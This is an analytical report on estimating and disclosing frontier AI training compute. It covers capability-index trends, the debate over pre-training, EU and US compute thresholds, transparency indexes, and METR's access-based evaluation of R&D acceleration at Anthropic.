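Errors also matter when they are as likely to be too high as too low. Suppose an analyst plots capability against the logarithm of compute and fits a line. A model with overestimated compute moves to the right on the plot without scoring any higher, and an underestimated one moves to the left without scoring any lower. The points spread out sideways, and the line through them becomes flatter. On average,

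fitted slope ≈ true slope × V ÷ (V + E)

where V is the variance of the models' true log compute and E is the variance of the errors.

The table applies this to the 90% ranges in Epoch AI's database. It assumes that a tenfold increase in compute really adds 10 points of capability, and that the errors are independent of the true values. About two thirds of the models lie within a factor of 3 of the middle value in the narrow group, and within a factor of 10 in the wide group.

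| Label on the compute figures | 90% range, either way | Fitted gain, narrow group | Fitted gain, wide group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | factor of 3 | 7.5 points | 9.2 points |
| Likely | factor of 10 | 4.0 points | 7.3 points |
| Speculative | factor of 31 | 2.3 points | 5.5 points |

Frontier models use similar amounts of training compute, and most of the figures for it are unreliable. A study of frontier models alone could therefore find that compute explains little of the difference in capability, even if compute matters as much as it ever did.

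This bias affects only plots with compute on the horizontal axis. In a plot of compute against date, random errors in compute move points up or down but leave the slope correct on average. Imputed compute figures create the opposite bias, making the link between compute and capability look too strong.

### Separating scale from better methods

Developers get more out of each FLOP over time, and analysts would like to know how much of AI's progress comes from this and how much from larger runs. A simple model of the problem is

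capability = a + b × log₁₀C + g × t

where b is the gain from a tenfold increase in compute, t is time in years, and g is the yearly gain from better methods. If log₁₀C rises by a steady amount r each year, capability rises by br + g each year. The trend reveals only that sum. An analyst who doesn't know r, or knows it but has no separate estimate of b, can divide the sum in any number of ways.

Open-weight models give a rough value for b. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores into one number, the smallest version of Llama 3.1 scores 115.4 and the largest 129.0. Their training compute differs by a factor of about 53, so a tenfold increase corresponds to about 7.9 points. GPT-4 scores 126.2 on the ECI and GPT-4.5 scores 137.6, a gain of 11.4 points. With the imputed compute figure for GPT-4.5, scale accounts for 3.8 of those points, a third of the gain.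 With the tenfold figure, it accounts for 7.9, more than two thirds. The share of the gain credited to two years of research therefore depends on GPT-4.5's training compute, which OpenAI hasn't published.

The calculation also counts all post-training as "better methods". Data from Anthropic show how large that part can be. On 4 December 2026, its chief science officer, Kaplan, published the company's pre-training loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in response to a similar curve from OpenAI. Pre-training loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds later. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) lists three versions of Claude Sonnet from the post: 3.5, the one users call 3.6, and 3.7. Their losses were nearly the same, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. A researcher who had only their release dates and scores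 could easily have attributed the ten-point gain to larger training runs.

### Plotting capability against time

The commonest way around missing compute figures is to leave compute out and plot capability against release date, since every released model has one. The ECI suits this because it covers models that never took the same tests. It rests on item response theory, a statistical method that exam designers use to compare students who sat different papers. In its usual form,

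expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

where c is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and s is 0.2, a model at 150 should score 50%, one at 155 should score 73%, and one at 160 should score 88%. The fitting procedure looks for the capabilities and difficulties that best match all the known scores at once. Two models with no test in common can still share a scale, provided that other models link their tests.

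Epoch AI's capability scale has no natural zero or unit. For example, adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would not change the predicted benchmark scores. Epoch AI evidently fixes the scale with two models, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at exactly 130 and GPT-5 at exactly 150 in every edition, with no margin of error. All other models' capability scores can change when new results are added. Between an edition with models up to December 2025 and the 1 September 2026 edition, GPT-5.2 rose from 152.0 to 153.3 and Llama 3 70B from 119.1 to 122.6.

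Epoch AI has also changed its index to use each model's best result across all settings instead of scoring configurations separately, according to the news site Aigazine. This reduces confusion over effort levels, but the index no longer shows what a model can do at a setting customers can afford.

In the September edition, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year among non-reasoning models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The faster trend includes 13 record-setting models, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5. Their developers haven't published training compute for any of them, so a trend against disclosed compute over the same two years would have had no data points.

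Epoch AI's trend line reaches a score of 168 in mid-November 2026, with a 90% range of about 164 to 174 for the next record-setting model. Epoch calculated the range by refitting the trend to 500 resampled versions of the data and adding the usual scatter of models around the line. The range accounts for uncertain scores and random variation, but it depends on progress continuing in a straight line.

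METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that progress on the ECI sped up by 90% around April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% around October 2024. Progress on both measures sped up in the same year even though they use different tests, so the acceleration is unlikely to be an accident of one set of benchmarks.

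A trend over time can show that progress sped up, but not why. Epoch AI noted that the acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. But its estimated start, April 2024, is five months before the first reasoning model, so either the date is imprecise or something else had already begun to help. Larger training runs, better data and more reinforcement learning could each produce the same trend. Release dates also don't show what labs are still developing. 凤凰网 counted three unreleased Anthropic models on Kaplan's charts, from August, September and November 2026.

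A single number per model also loses detail. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 170 on mathematics but only 164 on software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. None of the six, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

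### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

Lee gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166. *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter, gave it 169 on 11 November. The most likely reason is that Epoch AI added results and refitted the index in between. GPT-5.6 Sol's score also changed, from 161.1 in the 1 September data to 162 in Lee's article.

Three points is about the usual margin of error for new models. Claude Fable 5, for example, has a 90% range of 159 to 166. Three points is also the gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, so one of the figures could conceivably be for Astra's Pro version.

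The difference affects what a reader concludes about the trend. When OpenAI released Astra in early September, Epoch AI's trend line was at 165.3. A score of 166 is almost exactly on the line, while 169 is well above it, though still inside the 90% range. Mixing editions also distorts the rate of progress, which is a worse problem. Claude Fable 5 had set the previous record in June, at 162.5 in the September data. Rising from that score to 166 in three months is a rate of 15 points a year, while rising to 169 is a rate of nearly 28. An analyst who mixed editions could report that progress had doubled when the scores had only been recalculated. A trend should take all its scores from one edition, and anyone who quotes a score should include the edition's date.

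### Anthropic's version of the index

Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's method and at first also called its version the ECI. To avoid confusion, it renamed this version the Anthropic ECI (AECI) a day after publishing the Claude Mythos Preview system card. The AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few tests and models link the public and internal data, and Anthropic warns that AECI scores aren't directly comparable with public ECI scores.

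The confusion persists because the two indexes nearly agree on older models. GPT-4.5 scores 137 on Anthropic's index and 137.6 on Epoch AI's, and o1 scores 142.5 and 142.7. The indexes differ more on the highest-scoring models. In *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, Lifland (2026) cited two AECI scores from Kaplan's post, 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 186.3 for an unreleased model. A commenter in the thread gave Epoch AI's score for Fable 5.2 as about 173.

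That commenter then added the seven-point gap between the two Anthropic models to Epoch AI's score of 173, which put the unreleased model at about 180 on the public index, and compared that with a forecaster's threshold of 183 for automating coding work. This assumes that a point on Anthropic's index (AECI) equals a point on Epoch AI's (ECI), but the scales differ in their units as well as their level. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Fable 5.2, the AECI rose by 39 points and the ECI by 31. If that ratio still holds, seven AECI points equal about five and a half ECI points, and a rough corrected estimate for the unreleased model would be 178 or 179.

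Anthropic's index also shows how unstable a measured acceleration can be. Anthropic split its trend in two and divided the later slope by the earlier one. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on which of three models marked the split. Anthropic attributed the acceleration to advances by its human researchers, citing interviews with the people involved, and said that it could give outsiders little of the evidence. That explanation cannot be tested from the trend alone.

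### Did pre-training stop paying?

The longest-running argument over an undisclosed model began with GPT-4.5 and is about whether more pre-training still produces better models. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* recounted that employees at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had told reporters in late 2024 that their next models were falling short of expectations. OpenAI then released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, and many users found it disappointing.

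Some of the argument over pre-training comes from conflating three claims: that more of it no longer improves a model's predictions of text, that better predictions no longer make the model more useful, and only that companies could get more for their money elsewhere. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, held the third view and rejected the others. Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025) quotes him as concluding, from o1's better results on most problems, that pre-training wasn't the best use of compute that year. He also wrote that "pre-training isn't dead", as Transformer reported, and expected companies to return to it once the easy gains from reasoning ran out.

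OpenAI's loss figures, which its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published on 22 November 2026, make the comparison much clearer than it was at the time. The table combines the losses and AECI scores listed by oaoage with Epoch AI's September scores. The GPT-4o score in the last column is for the May 2024 version.

| Model | Pre-training loss | AECI | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
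| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

The sceptics' best reading starts with the equal losses in the first two rows, which fit reports that o1 and GPT-4o share a base model. Reasoning training on that base added about 15 points, while GPT-4.5's much larger pre-training run added about 10. GPT-4.5 was also very expensive to train and expensive to use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three days before it, scored 141.8 on the ECI, and GPT-4.1 matched it two months later. Training text may also have been running short. In the interview quoted in *GPT 4.5*, a member of the GPT-4.5 team said that OpenAI had become "much more data bound" for some aspects of the data.

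Defenders of pre-training compare GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o because neither had reasoning training. The loss fell, capability rose by about ten points, and GPT-4.5 became the strongest non-reasoning model on Epoch AI's list. TBPN Digest's *Pre-training isn't dead* (2025), a podcast summary, describes plots in which GPT-4.5's benchmark results were close to what a scaling curve predicted. On this view, reasoning training adds to what pre-training provides. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* cites open-source experiments in which reinforcement learning worked much better on models with more pre-training.

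Both readings fit the table, and a few undisclosed facts would help greatly in deciding between them, most importantly GPT-4.5's training compute. If the imputed figure is right, the Llama-based rate of 7.9 points per tenfold increase implies a gain of 3.8 points over GPT-4 from scale alone, and the actual gain of 11.4 points looks excellent. If the highest hardware estimate is right, the same rate implies 12.1 points from scale alone, which would mean that two years of better methods had added nothing. Whether GPT-4.5 falls on the curve therefore depends on which compute estimate is used.

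Parameter and token counts would also help. If OpenAI ran out of good text and made GPT-4.5 larger than the text justified, the model's results reflect a shortage of data rather than the effect of compute in general. A commenter on tmychow's post said that post-training had improved between generations and may have targeted the benchmarks, which makes pre-training very hard to judge "without access to the underlying base models". The best experiment would be to give GPT-4.5 the same reasoning training as o3 and compare the two. If OpenAI did this, it hasn't published the result.

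The releases of 2026 count against the strongest sceptical claim. Loss has kept falling at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's unreleased November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clear lead in capability. OpenAI made its largest pre-training run so far for GPT-6 Astra, which it would have been unlikely to do if it thought pre-training was useless. OpenAI credits the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" but doesn't separate their effects.

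It is still unclear whether additional compute is worth its price. If McCandlish's figure includes post-training, the best Claude models of early 2026 used at most about three times as much compute as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, based on Epoch AI's estimate for that model, and were far more capable. In that case, most of the improvement must have come from better data, designs and training methods. OpenAI's results are also hard to interpret. GPT-5.5 had a new pre-training run and scored 2.2 points more than GPT-5.4, which was released seven weeks earlier. At the general trend of 14 points a year, scores would have risen by 1.9 points in that time anyway.

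Even the forecasts from 2025 are hard to score. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he didn't expect a new pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027. Estimates for Astra range from 5.8 × 10^26 to 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP, so his forecast may already be wrong, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it is.

### Loss curves, open models, ranges and company totals

Published loss curves could become a substitute for compute figures, since they track pre-training directly. But each company measures loss on its own text with its own code, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. A company can also shift its reported loss by changing the training mix or the test format. And a falling loss doesn't show whether the company used more compute or used it better.

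Open-weight models with known compute can serve as reference points for closed models, as Llama 3.1 did above, but this assumes that closed models turn compute into capability at the same rate. That rate varies even among open models. Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5 72B both score about 129 on the ECI, but Alibaba trained Qwen with roughly a fifth of the compute. A closed model with the same score could plausibly have used either amount.

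Another approach is to give a range, such as "between 1.8 and 3.2 times a year" for GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. This shows the uncertainty better than either number alone, though it still leaves out the highest hardware estimate. Epoch AI also gave a range when it forecast how many notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. Its median forecast was about 30, with about 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. The scenarios differ in how much companies invest, how many models they release and how many of those models use close to as much training compute as the largest run. Epoch AI chose the scenarios partly by asking 13 of its staff for forecasts.

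A range that wide is of limited use to a regulator setting a threshold. The forecast will also be hard to check, because people can count a model only if they know its compute. McCandlish's remark suggests that fewer Claude models belong in the count than outsiders would have guessed, but it doesn't identify them.

Finally, analysts can track a company's total compute, which is often easier to estimate than the compute of any one of its models. But the total can move differently from the largest training run. The electrical power of OpenAI's data centres roughly tripled in 2025, yet GPT-5, released that year, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. An analyst who inferred the trend in training compute from the company's growth would probably have predicted an increase instead of a decrease.

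Figures on how a company divides its compute would narrow that gap. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing such figures and includes a first snapshot. Evaluators with internal data can learn more, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

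## Disclosure rules and access for outside evaluators

European regulators can now require developers to provide their models' parameter counts and training compute, and developers have invited a few outside evaluators to see similar figures. Very little of what regulators and evaluators learn this way becomes public.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. GPT-3, which took 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, would qualify. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack.

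The Act creates several records that bear on scale, and most of them are private.

| Record | What it contains about scale | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | architecture, parameter count, training compute and training time | the Commission's AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Information for downstream companies | architecture and parameter count | companies that build products on the model |
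| Notification of systemic risk | evidence that the model meets the threshold | the Commission |
| Summary of training content | amount of training data, in very broad bands | the public |
| List of systemic-risk models | which models are on it | the public |

*General-purpose AI models* reproduces a provision that requires authorities to keep the documentation they obtain confidential, including any trade secrets. A developer can therefore comply fully without telling the public how large its model is.

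The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The Commission could thus learn about a large training run before it ends. The Commission can add a model to the public list on grounds other than compute, and a developer can argue that a model above the threshold is exceptionally not a systemic risk. A model's presence on or absence from the list therefore doesn't prove whether its training compute exceeded the threshold.

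These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, order a recall, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission, 2025). Developers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. This extension covers Grok 4, released in July 2025, but not GPT-5, which OpenAI released five days after the cutoff.

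Developers of open-weight models can skip some of the documentation if they publish the parameters and information about the architecture and don't charge for the model. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk.

### How the Commission counts compute

The training compute counted under the EU AI Act can be much larger than the figure in a scaling study. For the Act's systemic-risk threshold, developers have to count all compute that contributed to the model's abilities before release, including pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. They can leave out safety tests, publicly available synthetic data, and experiments that only informed the researchers. BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*, a law firm's note, describes two accepted ways to estimate this compute: tracking graphics chip use, or calculating the number of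 operations from the model's architecture.

The rule on synthetic data can greatly increase the training compute a developer must count. If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for generating all 100. Suppose the model that generates the samples and the model trained on them both have N active parameters. Generating a token takes about 2N operations, so each token kept takes about 20N to produce, and training on it takes another 6N. The total under the rule is about 26N operations per training token, more than four times what C ≈ 6ND would give.

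Much about Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 is public, but even with exact parameter and token counts, an outsider can't tell whether it exceeds the European threshold without knowing about the later stages of training. Its pre-training and mid-training used about 7.0 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, but another 3 × 10^24 FLOP from reinforcement learning and private synthetic data would put it over.

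### The higher threshold in California and New York

Two American states set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP instead. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and defines a frontier model as one trained with more than that much compute, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers of such models must publish a report with each new release on matters such as intended uses and restrictions. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. They report serious incidents and their assessments of risk from internal use to a state agency rather than to the public. The law doesn't require them to publish a parameter count or a compute figure.

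New York's RAISE Act uses the same number of operations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The higher threshold may miss some of the strongest models. McCandlish said that most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some that had advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 FLOP. If his figure counts training compute the way California does, those models would not be frontier models under SB 53, although Anthropic could still have general duties under the law if it had trained a larger model.

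This is a known weakness of compute thresholds. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points out that different kinds of training convert compute into capability at different rates, and that reasoning training probably adds more capability per unit of compute than pre-training. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, had defended thresholds only as a trigger for further scrutiny, such as model evaluations, and wanted regulators to update them and combine them with other measures. That is a sensible use for a crude measure, but someone still has to know how much compute a model's training used.

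### Whether an outsider can tell

For many closed models, the error in an outside estimate is wider than the distance to the threshold. Suppose an estimate Ĉ has a 90% range of a factor k either way, and that the errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale. The chance that the true compute exceeds a threshold T is then

P(C > T) = Φ(1.645 × log₁₀(Ĉ/T) ÷ log₁₀k)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An estimate has to be k times the threshold before an outsider can be 95% sure that the model is over it. For the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI's three confidence labels would require the following:

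| Label | 95% sure the model is above | 95% sure the model is below |
|---|---|---|
| Confident (factor of 3) | estimate of at least 3 × 10^26 | estimate of at most 3.3 × 10^25 |
| Likely (factor of 10) | at least 10^27 | at most 10^25 |
| Speculative (factor of 31) | at least 3.1 × 10^27 | at most 3.2 × 10^24 |

The last requirement is more than half of what OpenAI's whole fleet could have supplied in 90 days at the end of 2025, so a speculative estimate can rarely establish that a model exceeds the threshold.

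For GPT-4.5, the chance of exceeding the threshold also depends on which compute estimate is used. An estimate of about 2 × 10^26 FLOP gives an 85% chance if the uncertainty is a factor of 3, or 69% if it is a factor of 10. The estimate imputed from benchmark scores, 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, gives 25% and 37%, respectively. GPT-6 Astra is easier to classify, since even the low hardware estimate is nearly six times the threshold.

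A developer that wrongly decided a model was exempt would therefore run little risk of an outsider proving the error. The Act lets companies that build on a model complain to the AI Office, but they have to give reasons, and an estimate with a hundredfold range is weak evidence for a complaint.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, using one flagship model per company. The average score was 40 out of 100. IBM scored highest, with 95, and xAI and Midjourney tied for lowest, with 14. The developers were most secretive about training data, training compute, and what happens to models after release.

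Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) covers 13 companies. Seven of them, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, filed their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. The models they scored included o3, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Grok 3, all of which now have successors.

*Stanford AI Index 2026* (2026), a news summary, presents the drop from the previous average of 58 as a 31% collapse in transparency. Some of that drop comes from changes in the measurement. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers changed the indicators, made several stricter, and scored four companies for the first time. Without two of those companies, xAI and Midjourney, the average would be about 45, so new entrants alone don't account for the drop. The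 effect of the stricter indicators is harder to remove.

The earlier rise has a similar problem. According to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the average was 37 in the first edition, in October 2023. The researchers searched for public information themselves for that edition, but asked developers to submit reports for the next. Rankings within a single edition are therefore more trustworthy than trends across editions. A high total also doesn't guarantee that a developer has disclosed the figures a scaling study needs, because developers can earn most of the points on other subjects.

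### What METR saw at Anthropic

An evaluator with internal access can examine figures that an index can only record as missing. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two or three full-time evaluators inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, and that they interviewed employees about fifteen times. They wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI doing the research. According to a passage from METR's report quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they saw measures of pre-training and reinforcement learning, the training compute for each, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future one.

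METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave multiples from 1.1 to 2.9.

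Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Mowshowitz argues that the unreleased models rule out a single jump at Claude Mythos with no other change of pace, a reading that the public models alone would allow.

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Taken literally, this means a growth rate of 1.9 would have been about 1.2 without AI. METR was more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. This finding is one of the most valuable in the report, even without a compute figure, because outsiders can't separate the effects of scale from those of better methods in closed models.

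The public can't check the redacted material, which included intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had negotiated the right to disclose that material was redacted and whether its findings depended on it, so readers at least know that some of the evidence is unpublished.

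Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between safety and capabilities. It publishes its own snapshot of compute allocation and says it plans to embed evaluators from several organisations to monitor such figures, but none of them has reported yet.

METR took no payment for the work. Donations fund the organisation, although AI companies give it access and free tokens (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press). One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that an evaluator that criticises redactions may have more trouble getting access next time, a problem that is harder to solve.

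Access can be much shallower than this. For its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores from 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one interview. METR also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own, and Anthropic could edit the summary. Readers can't tell from the phrase "independently evaluated" what kind of access an evaluator had.

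### When developers report on themselves

METR's access made it possible to compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a more hesitant private version, which gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a factor above 2 plausible. Using figures from that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

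The public statement was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but "roughly 2" would have been more informative. To its credit, Anthropic had also written privately that its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Without the private version, outsiders would have had little reason to question the public wording.

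Google DeepMind's account of its own research has had no comparable public examination. Google's October safety report on Gemini 4 Argon found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", but also found that AI was automating some parts of the work while people stayed involved. The news site Decrypt reported that DeepMind's internal capability index had risen steadily. Argon had scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

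That explanation could well be right, but testing it would require knowing Argon's training compute and having the data behind the index. METR's estimate for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis. Outsiders can't find out how much DeepMind's "steady" result would change if the analysis were varied in the same way.

Six weeks later the company's emphasis was different. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief, told the Financial Times that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in the quality and pace of the Gemini 4 releases. Google had made four of these releases between 13 October and 18 November. Both statements could be true, because automating parts of the work could speed up releases without speeding up the whole research process much. Conditions may also have changed, or DeepMind may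 speak differently in a safety report than in an interview, and no public evidence shows which explanation is correct.

### The argument over publication

Developers cite competition and safety as reasons for secrecy, as OpenAI did when it withheld GPT-4's design. Patel and Wong rejected the safety reason in the SemiAnalysis article that leaked the design. They wrote that OpenAI was hiding the architecture because others could replicate it, and predicted that Google, Meta, Anthropic and several other companies would soon have models as good as GPT-4.

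As predicted, several companies matched GPT-4 within about a year and a half. This makes the commercial motive believable, but it doesn't refute the safety argument. If a model is dangerous, there is more reason to withhold its design when the design is easy to copy. The rivals' success also doesn't show how much secrecy delayed them, because they may have learned from the leak.

How much a disclosure helps competitors depends on the details disclosed. A description of how Anthropic improved its training methods could save a competitor months, which is presumably why the algorithmic estimates disappeared from METR's report. A single FLOP total is far less useful to a rival, but it still has some value. Every competitor could learn from McCandlish's remark that a leading model was possible with less than 10^26 FLOP, and knowing that compute can be saved makes it worth looking for ways to do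 so. Anthropic evidently found that acceptable. Misuse is a weaker objection to publishing totals, because someone with harmful intentions can't do much with the parameter count of a model they can't download.

One argument for publication is that it would improve outside forecasts. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's central estimate. Policymakers who rely on outside forecasts would have planned for slower progress than the companies' own data implied.

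Enforcement is a less obvious reason to publish figures, because a regulator can demand them confidentially. Confidential filing works well if the regulator asks for the figures, understands them and acts on them, but nobody else can see whether it has. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) argues that recent laws and voluntary commitments favour confidential disclosure, and that this can't create trust by itself. In the United States, the writer Kelsey Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz endorsed the idea so that lawmakers could read the unredacted METR report.

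### Ranges instead of exact figures

A developer could publish a range for a model's parameter count, which would reveal less to rivals than an exact number. The documentation form that accompanies the EU's voluntary code of practice already uses bands for parameter counts, but its top band covers everything over 1 trillion. GPT-4's leaked 1.8 trillion, Grok 3's 3 trillion and the rumoured 10 trillion would all fall in that band.

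Reporting training compute in tenfold bands would be more useful. If OpenAI reported that GPT-4.5 used between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, everyone would know that it exceeded the American threshold and that the imputed estimate was too low. The growth rate from GPT-4 would still be uncertain, between 2.2 and 7.2 times a year, assuming Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4 is right.

The width of the band matters less over longer periods. GPT-6 Astra came a little over six years after GPT-3, whose compute OpenAI published. A band of 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP for Astra would mean that compute grew by a factor of 2.5 to 3.6 a year, and a band of 10^27 to 10^28 would mean a factor of 3.6 to 5.2. Either band would give a better estimate of OpenAI's long-run growth in compute than anyone outside the company can make now.

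An evaluator could also confirm whether a model is above a legal threshold, or whether one training run was larger than another, without releasing the underlying numbers. METR's finding about compute growth at Anthropic is close to this. This would reveal very little to rivals, but developers would have to let the evaluator choose some of the questions and publish unwelcome answers.
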